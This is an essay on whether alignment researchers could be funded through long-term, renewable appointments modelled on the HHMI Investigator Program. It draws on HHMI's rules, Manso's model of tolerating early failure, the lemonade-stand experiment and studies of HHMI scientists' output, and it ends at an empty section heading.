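# Long-term appointments for alignment researchers on the model of the HHMI Investigator Program

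## What an HHMI appointment is, and how alignment researchers are funded now

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private nonprofit based in Maryland that supports biomedical research across the United States. Its Investigator Program employs established scientists for renewable seven-year terms, lets them choose their research, and bases renewal on what they did during the term. By HHMI's count, more than 30 current or emeritus Investigators have won Nobel Prizes. The programme is a well-known example of person-based funding, which gives researchers money for work they choose themselves rather than for a plan approved in advance.

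Most academic life scientists in the United States depend instead on project grants, each of which pays for a described piece of work with a set duration and expected results. The main source is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compares the two kinds of funding, reports that the standard NIH grant, the R01, averaged $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007 and lasted three to five years. NIH panels often want so much preliminary evidence that applicants propose work they have already half done, and grantees have limited room to change course before the next application. According to MIT News's account of the comparison, the money stops at once if NIH declines to renew a grant.

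Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who check them. Researchers who do this work outside the AI companies often live on grants that last about a year. Funders could instead give some of them appointments on HHMI's model, which are renewable, fixed-term posts that provide a named person with a salary and research budget. Whether that would work depends on how much of HHMI's scheme a young field with few funders can reproduce.

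### From application to appointment

HHMI fills its posts through an open national competition. In the 2024 round, it appointed 26 of nearly 1,000 eligible applicants, or under 3 percent, according to Harvard Medical School.

*Grants 360°*, an undated guide for applicants at Johns Hopkins University, describes an earlier round. Applicants submit a brief research statement, an account of their five most significant scientific contributions, and information about their career and laboratory. The research statement doesn't need specific aims or detailed methods, both of which an NIH application requires. Reviewers, often current Investigators, take about nine months to cut the field to less than a tenth of its original size. The semi-finalists then have around five months to prepare. Each records a 15-minute talk, and later gives a three-minute presentation to an expert panel and answers questions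 for seven to ten minutes.

Selectors consider whether somebody else would answer the same scientific questions on a similar timeline if the candidate and their laboratory did not exist. HHMI calls this the "deletion test". Siobhan Brady, a plant biologist who became an Investigator in 2024, said at UC Davis Health's *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026) that she tried out her answer on peers inside and outside her field and rewrote whatever failed to convince them. Theanne Griffith, who holds an award from HHMI's programme for early-career faculty, had heard from a colleague that HHMI may be looking for scientists who are either at the very top of an established area or doing something that no one else does.

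A successful applicant becomes an HHMI employee but keeps their laboratory and faculty post at their university or research institute, called the host institution. HHMI covers the Investigator's salary, benefits and research budget, and makes occupancy payments to the host for the laboratory space. HHMI sets pay on its own scale and does not negotiate it. It bars Investigators from the most senior administrative jobs, such as dean of a school, and typically shares intellectual property with the researcher and the university.

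Each Investigator in the 2024 cohort was to receive roughly $11 million over seven years, or about $1.6 million a year, including salary and equipment. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* put the figure at about $8 million for each of the 19 scientists in the 2018 cohort.

HHMI money usually comes on top of project grants. Neil Hunter, an Investigator at UC Davis, held two NIH R01 grants before HHMI appointed him in 2009 and has had NIH money ever since. He told the workshop that HHMI generally expects its Investigators to keep federal funding. The appointment adds freedom to pursue unplanned work, which let his laboratory follow up a small observation that grew into one of its main projects. HHMI does not require Investigators to complete everything in their applications.

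NIH grants also helped HHMI choose its investigators. In the 1990s, according to Azoulay and colleagues, HHMI's judges took a federal grant as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory, and they looked for at least one high-impact paper written without the candidate's former mentor. HHMI was choosing from people whom another large funder had already evaluated and funded. A funder of alignment research would have much less of this prior screening to rely on.

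### Review, renewal and phase-out

HHMI reviews Investigators towards the end of each term and can renew them any number of times. The review is much like the first selection. Bodo Stern of HHMI, in the talk *How HHMI Evaluates Science* (Stern 2019), lists its parts as a research report, the five most significant papers, an account of mentoring and service to the community, a presentation on accomplishments and future plans, and a question session. The Investigator picks the five papers and writes a short statement on the impact of each. Preprints (papers made public before a journal has accepted them) count, and any paper not yet published must be publicly available as a preprint.

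Stern also says that HHMI disregards the number of papers, the journals they appeared in, and the amount of grant money the scientist has raised. HHMI has since done more to hide journal names. Griffith told the UC Davis Health workshop that researchers may not show them on slides. As she understood it, Investigators up for renewal submit revised preprints instead of the journal versions. Hunter had recently written a six-page renewal narrative with 203 citations. HHMI had also asked him for specific examples of difficulties with people he supervised, such as a dispute over authorship, and did not want a general philosophy of mentoring.

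Reviewers advise HHMI's leadership, which makes the decisions. Some reviewers serve for long periods and others for a single session, and HHMI evaluates the reviewers too. HHMI lists 35 members of its standing Scientific Review Board, which takes part in reappointment decisions. They come from American universities, from research institutes in Britain, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Israel, and in one case from a drug company. A cell biologist up for renewal can thus expect competent judges whose livelihoods do not depend on HHMI.

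Much of what economists know about the programme's effects comes from data on 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the rules have changed since. The left column below is based on Azoulay and colleagues, and the right column is based on HHMI's current pages, Stern and *Grants 360°*.

| | Cohorts of 1993–1995 | Recent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Nomination by a research institution | Application by the scientist |
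| First term | Three, five or seven years, according to academic rank | Seven years for everyone |
| Written material for renewal | Five papers from the past five years and a short proposal for the next five | Research report, five papers or preprints with impact statements, account of mentoring |
| Hearing | Oral defence before a panel with no HHMI researchers on it | Recorded talk, then questions from an expert panel |
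| After a failed review | Two years of further funding | Two years on full salary, with an unchanged laboratory budget |

In that sample, 70 percent of the scientists had a first term of five years, 15 percent had three years, and 15 percent had seven, so the evidence is mostly about five-year terms. Full professors in the 1990s already had seven-year first terms. The 2018 term was new only in applying to everyone, although Inside Philanthropy called it a first for the programme. The short proposal tells the panel where the scientist means to go next. It isn't a project plan, and nobody later checks the work against it item by item.

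Investigators who fail a review receive a final period of support called a phase-out. HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, last reviewed in October 2025, sets the standard phase-out at two years. Its stated purpose is to give scientists time to adjust their laboratories and look for other funding. They remain HHMI employees with full salary and benefits, and they continue to attend HHMI's scientific meetings. Their laboratory budgets stay at the level they were when the phase-out began. An investigator who fails the review after a first seven-year term therefore receives nine years of support in total.

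The policy contains several further provisions that a copy of the scheme would have to accept or drop:

- An Investigator who finds a new source of money early can leave with at least nine months to go, and HHMI will pay what remains of the salary and laboratory budget to the host institution as a gift for their research, up to $1.5 million.
- An Investigator who would rather not face a review can skip it and ask for the two-year phase-out directly.
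- After two successful reviews, an Investigator can ask for a final period of up to five years in place of the next review. HHMI decides on the written materials alone, and the request is binding.
- An Investigator who asks for an early review in the first term and fails it goes straight into the two-year phase-out, and forfeits whatever was left of the term.

The five-year option lets a scientist with a long record wind down or finish a last large project without having to win another competition.

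### Who can apply

HHMI has recently moved the programme towards older scientists and made its competitions less frequent. Applicants used to need more than five and no more than 15 years of professional experience after training, according to *Investigator Program*, a UT Dallas page for its own faculty. HHMI now requires at least seven years since the first independent faculty post and sets no upper limit. Competitions used to be held every three years, but UC Davis Health now lists one every five years, with the next open from 28 September 2027 to 7 March 2028.

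It is less clear which universities can take part. Montanari (2024), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*, reported that HHMI planned to restrict the next round to institutions with no more than one current Investigator. Montanari's sources were two Investigators who had attended an internal meeting. A spokesperson confirmed only that the round would have a "new focus" and promised details in January 2025. By Montanari's count, the rule would have excluded 39 institutions, led by Stanford with 22 Investigators and Berkeley with 21.

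That round was to open in late 2025, almost two years before the opening date that UC Davis Health now gives. It is unclear whether the restriction still applies under the new schedule. UC Davis has at least two Investigators, Hunter and Brady, so the restriction would exclude its faculty, yet the university advertises the 2027 competition to them without mentioning any limit. This is weak evidence that HHMI has dropped the restriction. The listing gives only the rule on career stage, so the full conditions for 2027 could still include a limit on universities.

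### Alignment research and how its researchers are paid

The seven-year eligibility rule suggests that HHMI's model would be hard to apply to alignment research. HHMI picks people with long independent records in settled disciplines, and alignment research is so young that few people could show such a record.

Many alignment researchers also call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term, which goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, describes a field whose researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods and examples of good work. One alignment researcher may study a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing, while another proves theorems about idealised agents and a third designs ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Each may doubt that the others' results bear on the problem. Biologists on an HHMI panel also disagree about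 many things, but they agree on what a gene is and roughly on what a convincing experiment looks like.

Independent alignment researchers, those without a post at a company, nonprofit or university, have typically lived on grants lasting about twelve months. This figure is a rule of thumb from people familiar with such grants, not a count of awards. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has long been a main source of money for early-stage researchers outside universities, accepts applications all year. In late 2024 its managers assumed stipends of about $100,000 a year. Many applicants come from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. In most cohorts, more than two thirds of participants have applied to the fund for money to continue their work.

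Larger funders tend to make larger grants, which suit organisations better than individuals. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), made most of its AI safety grants in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. Even the largest organisations seem to have had to seek new funding from it every two to four years.

Someone on a twelve-month grant who wants no gap in income has to reapply several months before it ends, with perhaps half a year of results to show. This makes a project that needs eighteen months to produce results a poor choice, however promising it is. There is also no phase-out, so if the next application fails, the researcher's income ends when the current grant does.

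Researchers usually avoid this in one of three ways, each with a drawback. AI companies employ safety teams and through them pay for a large fraction of all technical work on AI safety. These jobs offer an open-ended salary and access to the company's models and computing, but the employer sets the priorities, and people who hope to be hired by a company may hesitate to criticise it. A nonprofit research group offers colleagues and a regular salary, but the group itself depends on grants, so its staff's jobs depend on the next renewal. Tenured professors have the safest salaries in the field. However, tenure takes many years to reach and does not pay for students, staff or computing, so professors commonly return to project grants to fund them.

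Some people in and around the field have therefore argued for grants of two to five years. Recipients would write fewer applications, funders would read fewer, and both could plan further ahead. The more important argument is that longer grants offer security. People value a stable income more as they get older, and more again if they are raising children, so a field that offers only one-year grants will tend to lose experienced people. Funders may underrate this because grantmakers themselves usually have something close to permanent employment. Security may also cost funders little, because some researchers have applied every year for years and never been refused. A funder that promised such a person several years at once would mostly be committing money it would have spent anyway, and the recipient would probably return any they didn't need. On this view, a longer grant can be better value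 than a higher salary or a nicer office.

The argument is strong for that group and weaker for others. A funder learns a good deal from a newcomer's first year of work that it could not have known beforehand, and if it commits to five years at the start, it gives up the chance to act on what it learns. People would plausibly return unspent money, but this is untested. A five-year project grant also differs from an HHMI appointment, because it still binds the researcher to a description of the work and can end as abruptly as a one-year grant.

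Independent researchers also complain that the field has no plan for long-term funding outside the companies. In their experience, the first grant is fairly easy to get, but after a year or two the recipient either looks for a job at a big laboratory or does not know what to do next. They argue that project funding suits people who can leave an occupation for a year, complete the project and go back. This is harder in alignment research, because a newcomer needs perhaps a year of study before being of much use, and after two years away may never be able to return to the old career.

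They compare their position with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker thought experiment. A man stranded in the desert offers to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. Once there, he will have nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who foresees this leaves him behind. In the comparison, the researcher is the driver, who gives up years now on the understanding that support will follow, and the field is the hitchhiker. The parallel is imperfect because a funder that deals with researchers year after year has a reputation to protect, and the hitchhiker does not. Still, the problem in both cases is that the promise isn't binding, and with a longer grant the researcher would only find that out later.

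### What the model depends on

A funder that copied only the seven-year term would have copied the easiest part of HHMI's scheme. The term works together with several other conditions:

1. Tolerance of early failure. The funder commits itself not to end support because the first attempts did not work. If this makes researchers bolder, the careers of HHMI's own Investigators ought to show it.
2. Selection of the person. Somebody has to pick people without a project plan to go by, which calls for neutral reviewers: judges competent in the subject who gain or lose nothing by the verdict, in money, career or the standing of their own approach.
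3. Retrospective review. The decision on renewal rests on what the researcher did during the term and not on a proposal, so the reviewers need some common idea of what good work is.
4. A promise that the funder will keep. Seven years and a phase-out are a long time to rely on one payer, and more so under funder concentration, the dependence of most of a field's independent research on a few sources of money.
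5. A term of the right length, together with the pay, computing and host institution that the work requires.

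## Why tolerance of early failure should lead to bolder research

A researcher who will lose their funding after one bad year has good reason to choose work that will probably succeed. The economist Gustavo Manso modeled this problem in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), mainly with company managers in mind, though he also applied the model to academic tenure. He also co-authored the comparison between HHMI and NIH scientists.

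### A known method and an untried one

The model has two periods. In each, the researcher uses either a known method or a new one, and either succeeds or fails. Only the known method's success rate is known in advance, so using that method teaches nobody anything. Manso assumes that the new method is less likely to succeed at the first attempt, but that one success would make it look like the better of the two. The researcher can therefore use the first period as a test, keep the new method if it works and go back to the known one if it doesn't. Manso calls this exploration, and calls repeating the known method exploitation.

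This invented example shows when a new method is worth testing. Suppose each period is a term of funding, and the known method succeeds with probability 0.5 in each term. The new method succeeds with probability 0.4 at first and 0.8 after a success. This implies a probability of about 0.13 after a failure, so a researcher who fails goes back to the known method.

A researcher who plays safe in both terms can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 successes. A researcher who explores can expect 0.4 in the first term. In the second term, they can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the cases where the new method worked, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from the cases where it failed and they went back to the safe method. The total is 1.02, so exploring is slightly better overall, although it lowers the chance of success in the first term from 0.5 to 0.4.

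The funder's rules can change which choice is better. If a first failure ends the funding, the explorer loses the 0.30 and is left with 0.72, while the cautious researcher gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the funder ignores the first term and rewards only success in the second, exploring is clearly better.

| Funder's rule | Playing safe | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in both terms count | 1.00 | 1.02 |
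| Both terms count, but a first failure ends the funding | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Only success in the second term counts | 0.50 | 0.62 |

If the known method succeeds with probability *p*, and the new method with probability *q* at the first attempt and *r* after a success, exploring is worthwhile when *q* is at least *p* / (1 + *r* − *p*), which is about 0.385 in this example. If a first failure ends the funding, the threshold rises to about 0.417. The threat therefore changes the researcher's decision only when *q* is between those two figures. Rewarding only the second term encourages too much exploration. The researcher then loses nothing by failing in the first term, so they would try any new idea with a chance of success above zero, including many that a funder would rather they didn't try.

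Manso points out that more time favours exploring, because the researcher can use what they learned for longer. With a third term, exploring yields at least 1.64 expected successes, compared with 1.50 (1.00 + 0.50) for playing safe. If a failure in the first term ends the funding, exploring is still ahead, by 1.04 to 1.00.

### What the funder has to promise

The example leaves out effort. In Manso's full model, the researcher can also shirk, which takes no effort and succeeds least often. The funder sees only the results, so its rules have to discourage both shirking and playing safe. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period, because the known method is more likely to produce it. It does pay for success in the second period, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

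For the riskiest work, the funder may do best to reward an early failure as well. The funder cannot see which method a researcher used, so it has to infer this from the results. In the invented example, an explorer is 1.2 times as likely as a cautious researcher to fail in the first term (0.6 against 0.5) and 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice (0.32 against 0.25). Two successes are therefore better evidence of exploring than an early failure, and the funder should reward them. If the new method were less likely to succeed, an early failure could be the better evidence. Manso suggests severance pay as one way to reward failure when the funder ends its support, and HHMI's two-year phase-out has a similar effect.

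The funder also has to commit in advance. Manso proves that a series of one-period contracts works as well as a long contract for getting people to repeat a known method, but is always worse for exploration. In a one-period contract, rewarding success favours the known method, and rewarding failure encourages shirking. If the new method takes much more effort than the known one, no series of short contracts will get anybody to try it. A long commitment may oblige the funder to keep paying someone it would by then prefer to drop. Manso's academic example is tenure. Researchers who know they will keep their jobs are willing to try directions that will probably fail.

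Finally, the researcher has to find out whether the first attempt worked. Without that feedback, trying the new method in the example is worse than never trying it. Using it in both terms yields 0.80 expected successes, and using it once before returning to the old method yields 0.90.

Manso concludes that the threat of losing funding discourages both shirking and exploring. It can therefore encourage exploration among people who would otherwise do very little, but it does harm among people who are mainly tempted to play safe.

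### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then learned their profit. In a letter, the previous manager recommended the business district and a recipe that had worked there, and said they had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but participants who moved there had to change at least two other settings substantially before they earned as much as they would have by following the letter.

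The experimenters assigned participants at random to one of five contracts, with payments in francs worth one US cent each.

| Contract | Participants | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs a period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
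| As above, but early profits below 800 francs end the experiment | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| As above, with 250 francs for anyone cut off | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The contract that ignored early profits did best, as the model predicts, and also produced the highest average profit per period, 111 francs, against 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for ordinary profit-sharing. The fixed wage did worse although it also let people fail without losing pay. People on the fixed wage spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 under the other two contracts, and kept fewer notes. They were free to explore but earned nothing extra for finding a better location. An appointment with no review at the end would have the same weakness.

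There is strong evidence that the threat of termination does harm, but weaker evidence that severance pay repairs it. The last two figures in the right-hand column leave out people the experimenters cut off after period 10, who were 18 percent of the group without severance and 27 percent of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso looked at everyone's location at the end of the first ten periods, the threat still reduced the share at the school, but the benefit of severance was no longer statistically significant. Severance did increase exploration in those periods, though the increase was only just statistically significant.

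In a second experiment, 30 people chose between a gold mine with known odds and an untried one. When the untried mine had a 35 percent chance of being rich, 24 of them tried it first if they were paid only for the second period, compared with nine under ordinary profit-sharing. When the chance was only 5 percent, paying only for the second period led more than half of the participants to stay at home in the first, and an employer would have earned more from ordinary profit-sharing. Paying only for later success is thus a good rule only where a fair share of new ideas are worth trying.

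Both experiments gave participants exact and immediate results, and the lemonade task always had a better location to find. Participants earned about $24 for an hour's work, with no career at stake and no prior opinion about where to sell lemonade. The results are good evidence that people respond to such contracts roughly as Manso predicts, but weak evidence of how much a trained scientist would change course. A repeat of the lemonade experiment, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, may provide independent confirmation. The registry entry for *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of April 2026.

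### The case for stopping early

An opposing model favours funding many projects and stopping most of them early. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) describes a funder that cannot identify exceptional projects at the start but can re-evaluate projects later and abandon some. To maximise the total expected value of its projects, the funder should start fewer and support them for a long time. If it wants as many exceptional projects as possible, it should start a large number and drop a high proportion. The two aims conflict most when early evaluations are very uncertain but soon become more accurate.

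Pursuing breakthroughs in this way lowers expected value. Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, a master's thesis that extends the model, attributes the loss partly to the cost of evaluating so many projects and partly to money spent on those that the funder later abandons. Research that produces no breakthrough can still add to the general knowledge that later work depends on.

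The invented example shows the same conflict. Suppose 100 researchers all try new methods, and 40 succeed in the first term. A tolerant funder keeps everyone and can expect 102 successes over two terms, 72 from new methods and 30 from people who went back to the known method. A strict funder replaces the 60 who failed with newcomers who each try another new method. It can expect only 96 successes, but all from new methods, so it does better if only new methods can produce a breakthrough.

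This calculation assumes that researchers will try new methods whatever the funder does. José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, objects to the same assumption in the model of Vilkkumaa and colleagues. He argues that researchers devise their projects according to what they expect funders to support, so funders do not choose from a fixed pool. If scientists propose ambitious work only when they are confident of having time to finish it, a funder known for stopping projects early will receive few ambitious proposals. In the example, every researcher under the strict rule prefers 0.75 to 0.72 and chooses the safe option, so the strict funder gets no successes from new methods.

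The lemonade experiment supports Ricón on this point, since the threat of termination cut exploratory choices in the first ten periods from 82 to 47 percent. But his reply doesn't refute the opposing model. A funder could offer many short grants to people who would take risks anyway, or who have another job to return to, and lose little by stopping early. The case for long appointments is strongest for researchers who depend on the funder for their living and whose projects take longer than a year to show results.

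### Freedom, time and money

Advocates of HHMI's approach often sum it up as "fund people, not projects". The slogan does not distinguish between the freedom to change direction, the length of support and the amount of money, which a funder can provide separately.

In the two-term example, the new method is worth trying only if the researcher has both a second term and the freedom to go back to the safe method. A researcher who has two terms but must stick with the new method after a failure, as on a five-year project grant, can expect only 0.80 successes, 0.22 fewer than one who can go back. A researcher who is free to choose but has only one term, as on a one-year personal stipend, will choose the safe method, because its chance of success is 0.5 and the new method's is 0.4.

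The argument doesn't depend on the amount of money. If a larger budget doubled the value of every success, the researcher's choice between the known method and a new one would stay the same. A budget affects exploration when the new method needs something expensive that the known one doesn't, which in alignment research is often computing power.

Actual awards combine the three in different amounts. Nintil compares HHMI with the Director's Pioneer Award, an NIH scheme that also asks for a broad research plan rather than a detailed project. At the time of Ricón's comparison, the Pioneer Award paid about $700,000 a year for five years. HHMI paid about $1 million a year for a nominal seven years, but it renewed most of its Investigators, so the funding lasted about 15 years in practice. If HHMI's scientists do better than Pioneers, the difference could come from the money, the time or both.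 Ricón also doubts that funding for projects or funding for people exists in a pure form. NIH grantees spend part of their project money on other work, and HHMI may consider what candidates want to study as well as how good they are.

A funder can also promise to tolerate failure without adopting the rest of HHMI's model. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme funds risky projects, selecting them from anonymised applications and partly by lot. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, the programme tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure. A funder of alignment research could adopt that policy immediately, but it would be worth little to a researcher with no other income unless some support continued after a failure.

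### Which premises alignment research meets

Alignment research meets some of Manso's premises. The field has many untried approaches, and most will probably fail at the first attempt. Grantmakers see what a researcher produces but know little about the options the researcher passed over. An independent researcher on a twelve-month grant is close to the case in the second row of the first table. Researchers who have had their grants renewed every year are safer, but they cannot count on another renewal.

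It is less clear that alignment research has a known method in Manso's sense. Extending an established agenda is safe for a researcher's career because it will probably produce a paper, but nobody can estimate as confidently how likely that paper is to help people control systems more capable than themselves. If most established agendas won't help with this, exploring is worth far more than the 0.02 in the example. If they are sound and mainly need more work, a funder that encourages everyone to explore will slow them down.

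The premise about feedback most needs testing. A lemonade seller learns the profit at the end of every period, but an alignment researcher may finish a term without knowing whether the idea worked, and reviewers may be no better able to recognise a success. The argument for exploring also depends on researchers having a second term in which to use what they learned in the first. For that, the funder must be able to keep its promise, and the research problem must still matter in the same form several years later.

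It is also unknown how alignment researchers would respond to longer appointments. Many of them chose the field because they think the problem is urgent. That makes shirking less likely, which weakens the case for the threat of termination. But it may also mean that some already take all the risks they think worthwhile. A longer appointment would give these researchers security without making their work bolder. A funder could easily get some evidence by asking applicants for two short plans, one for a twelve-month grant and one for a seven-year appointment. If the plans hardly differed, the funder would have less reason to expect bolder research from a longer term.

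## What studies of HHMI and similar awards found

The best-known test of Manso's theory on working scientists is a comparison of HHMI Investigators with NIH-funded researchers, which Azoulay and colleagues published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011. Their preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment nearly doubles the number of very highly cited papers a scientist publishes, a figure that advocates of person-based funding often cite. But HHMI picks people who would probably have done well anyway, so the result depends on the choice of comparison group.

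### How the comparison worked

Azoulay and colleagues had no data on scientists whom HHMI had narrowly rejected, who would have been the ideal comparison group. Instead, they compared the 73 Investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes from five charitable programmes: Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen. These programmes pick about 60 life scientists a year, all in their first two years of running a laboratory. As at HHMI, senior scientists judge the person rather than a project. However, the awards are modest and cannot be renewed. A Pew award paid $60,000 a year for four years, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

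The two groups had the same average career age and worked at similar institutions, but the HHMI scientists were already ahead before their appointments. They had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. (A paper is in the top 1 percent if other papers cite it more often than 99 percent of life-science articles from the same year.)

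"Incentives and Creativity" weighted the prize winners to make them more like the HHMI group. It estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from sex, degree, career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of influential papers from the scientist's own laboratory. A prize winner with an estimated chance of 50 percent counted as one person, and one with a chance of 10 percent counted as a ninth of a person. The paper left out four HHMI scientists whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

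They also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. For example, in the raw averages, HHMI scientists had 2.3 times as many top-1-percent papers as the prize winners before appointment and 3.0 times as many afterwards, so the ratio grew by about 30 percent. Any fixed advantage, such as greater ability or conscientiousness, affects both periods and cancels out. The published estimates also adjust for age and calendar year, and the preferred estimate combines this method with weighting.

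### What changed after an appointment

The table shows how many more papers HHMI scientists published than the controls, with the published coefficients converted to percentages.

| Papers, by citations | No adjustment | Weighted controls | Change over time | Change over time, weighted controls (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25 percent | 67% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
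| Top 5 percent | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1 percent | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |

Under every method, the increase is largest for the most highly cited papers. But the sample is small, so the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a modest effect from a very large one. For papers in the top 1 percent by citations, the standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 215 percent for the preferred estimate and about 8 to 92 percent for the simpler one.

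The increase also took four to five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the HHMI scientists and the weighted controls published at about the same rate. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former Investigators whether they had needed time to retool. Some had been eager to move at once to a new disease or laboratory organism, while others waited until their first renewal before they branched out.

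The preferred estimate leaves out much of this slow start. It compares output in 1986–1994 with output in 1998–2006, a period that begins three to five years after appointment and ends up to 13 years after it. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a funder would see in the first few years of a scheme. The simpler estimate includes the early years, which may partly explain why it is lower.

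HHMI's second review was stricter than its first. Of the 71 Investigators in this part of the analysis, 11 (15.5 percent) lost their posts at the first review. Of the remaining 60, 17 (28.3 percent) lost theirs at the second, so about three in five passed both. The number of papers an Investigator had published made no measurable difference at the first review, however highly cited the papers were. At the second, each additional paper raised the chance of renewal by about 2 percentage points, and each additional top-1-percent paper raised it by about 5. This fits what Investigators said about the first panel, which was that it mainly wanted to see that they had started uncertain new projects. HHMI still ended 11 appointments at the first review, so its tolerance of early failure was limited.

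There is also some evidence that appointees changed direction. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with keywords from a fixed list. Before adjustment, 8.5 percent of the keywords on HHMI scientists' later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prize winners. After adjustment, the estimated overlap was about 10 percent lower for the HHMI scientists. A slightly wider range of journals also cited their work.

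The evidence that HHMI scientists worked on newer topics is weaker. Their keywords had been in use for slightly less time, but the difference was statistically significant under only some methods. On Nintil, Ricón reads the coefficient of 0.027 as a fraction of a year and calls it negligible. The small standard errors suggest that it is a proportion instead, in which case the HHMI scientists' keywords were about seven months newer, still a small difference given an average age of 23 years.

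HHMI scientists applied for fewer NIH grants than the controls between 2003 and 2008 (an average of 3.2 compared with 5.1), and NIH panels gave their applications worse scores. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the panels disliked exploratory work, but add that scientists with HHMI money may have put less effort into their proposals.

Mario Capecchi is their example of the panels' caution. He applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had good evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the resulting methods. Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed. His case shows that ambitious work on a project grant can put a scientist's funding at risk, and that some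 scientists accept that risk. Those who took the same risk and lost their laboratories are much less well known.

### Whether the same scientists would have done as well anyway

Ricón's main objection is that the weighting can correct only for differences recorded in the data. HHMI's judges read candidates' papers and plans closely, and may have seen promise that grant and citation records don't show. The model of who received an appointment has a pseudo-R² of 0.16, so it predicts HHMI's choices only a little better than the overall appointment rate does. Ricón treats this number as the share of variance explained, which isn't quite what it measures, but he is right that most of what determined HHMI's choices remains unknown.

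Ricón compares the controls with investment managers who have had five good years. Some are skilled and some were lucky, but their records look the same at that point, and the lucky ones later fall back to average. If the weighting favored prize winners who had been lucky, their output would later decline, and HHMI scientists would seem to have benefited from their appointments even if the money did nothing. The controls' output of top-5-percent papers did decline, and he points out that the paper does not explain why.

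The timing counts somewhat against this account. Lucky scientists should start to fall back soon after the date of the comparison, but the controls kept up with the HHMI group for about three years. Papers often appear years after the work they report, though, so this evidence isn't decisive.

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They compare each scientist with the same scientist's earlier record, so a fixed difference in talent cannot produce their result. HHMI's judges could still have recognised people who were about to branch out, but Azoulay and colleagues think this unlikely. Before appointment, the two groups were much alike in the novelty of their topics and in the range of journals citing them. The same kind of senior scientist, and sometimes the same person, also sat on the prize panels, so HHMI's judges should have had no special skill at spotting such people.

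The argument about the judges is weaker than it looks, because equally skilled judges will choose better when they have more evidence. The prize panels assessed people who had only just started their own laboratories, while HHMI typically assessed people who were close to a tenure decision and had several more years of independent work to show.

The study's other defence is that HHMI scientists also failed more often, which should not have happened if HHMI had merely picked winners. The study counted as a "flop" any later paper that ranked lower by citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment date, and found about 35 percent more flops in the HHMI group.

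However, a scientist who publishes more papers will produce more weak ones without taking more risks. With weighted controls, HHMI scientists published about 25 percent more papers and between 31 and 37 percent more flops, so the number of flops per paper rose only slightly. In the raw data, HHMI scientists averaged 3.48 flops and prize winners averaged 3.45. Ricón's summary, that the fraction of little-cited work increased, is a stronger claim than the paper makes. HHMI scientists probably did take more risks, but the change in keywords is better evidence of this than the number of flops.

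Ricón also prefers the simpler estimate for top-1-percent papers, which he gives as 43 percent (the coefficient works out at 44). He says the paper admits that its 97 percent figure is more exposed to bias from trends already under way before the appointments. The paper actually says this about the simpler method, which is valid only if both groups would have followed parallel paths without HHMI. The 97 percent figure comes from the other method, which was chosen because it weights the controls to follow a similar path before the appointments. Ricón therefore has the two methods the wrong way round, but he is right that neither can deal with promise that only the judges could see.

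When HHMI chose these scientists, universities nominated the candidates. Azoulay and colleagues argue that adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward, so the programme was less likely to attract people who would have explored anyway. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly. Scientists now apply for themselves, so the argument from nomination would not apply to a study of the current programme.

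The study leaves little doubt that HHMI can identify people who will do unusually influential work. The appointment itself probably helped too, since every method gives a positive result and the increase is concentrated where the theory predicts it. But the true effect could easily be half the headline figure or less.

### More money, or better terms

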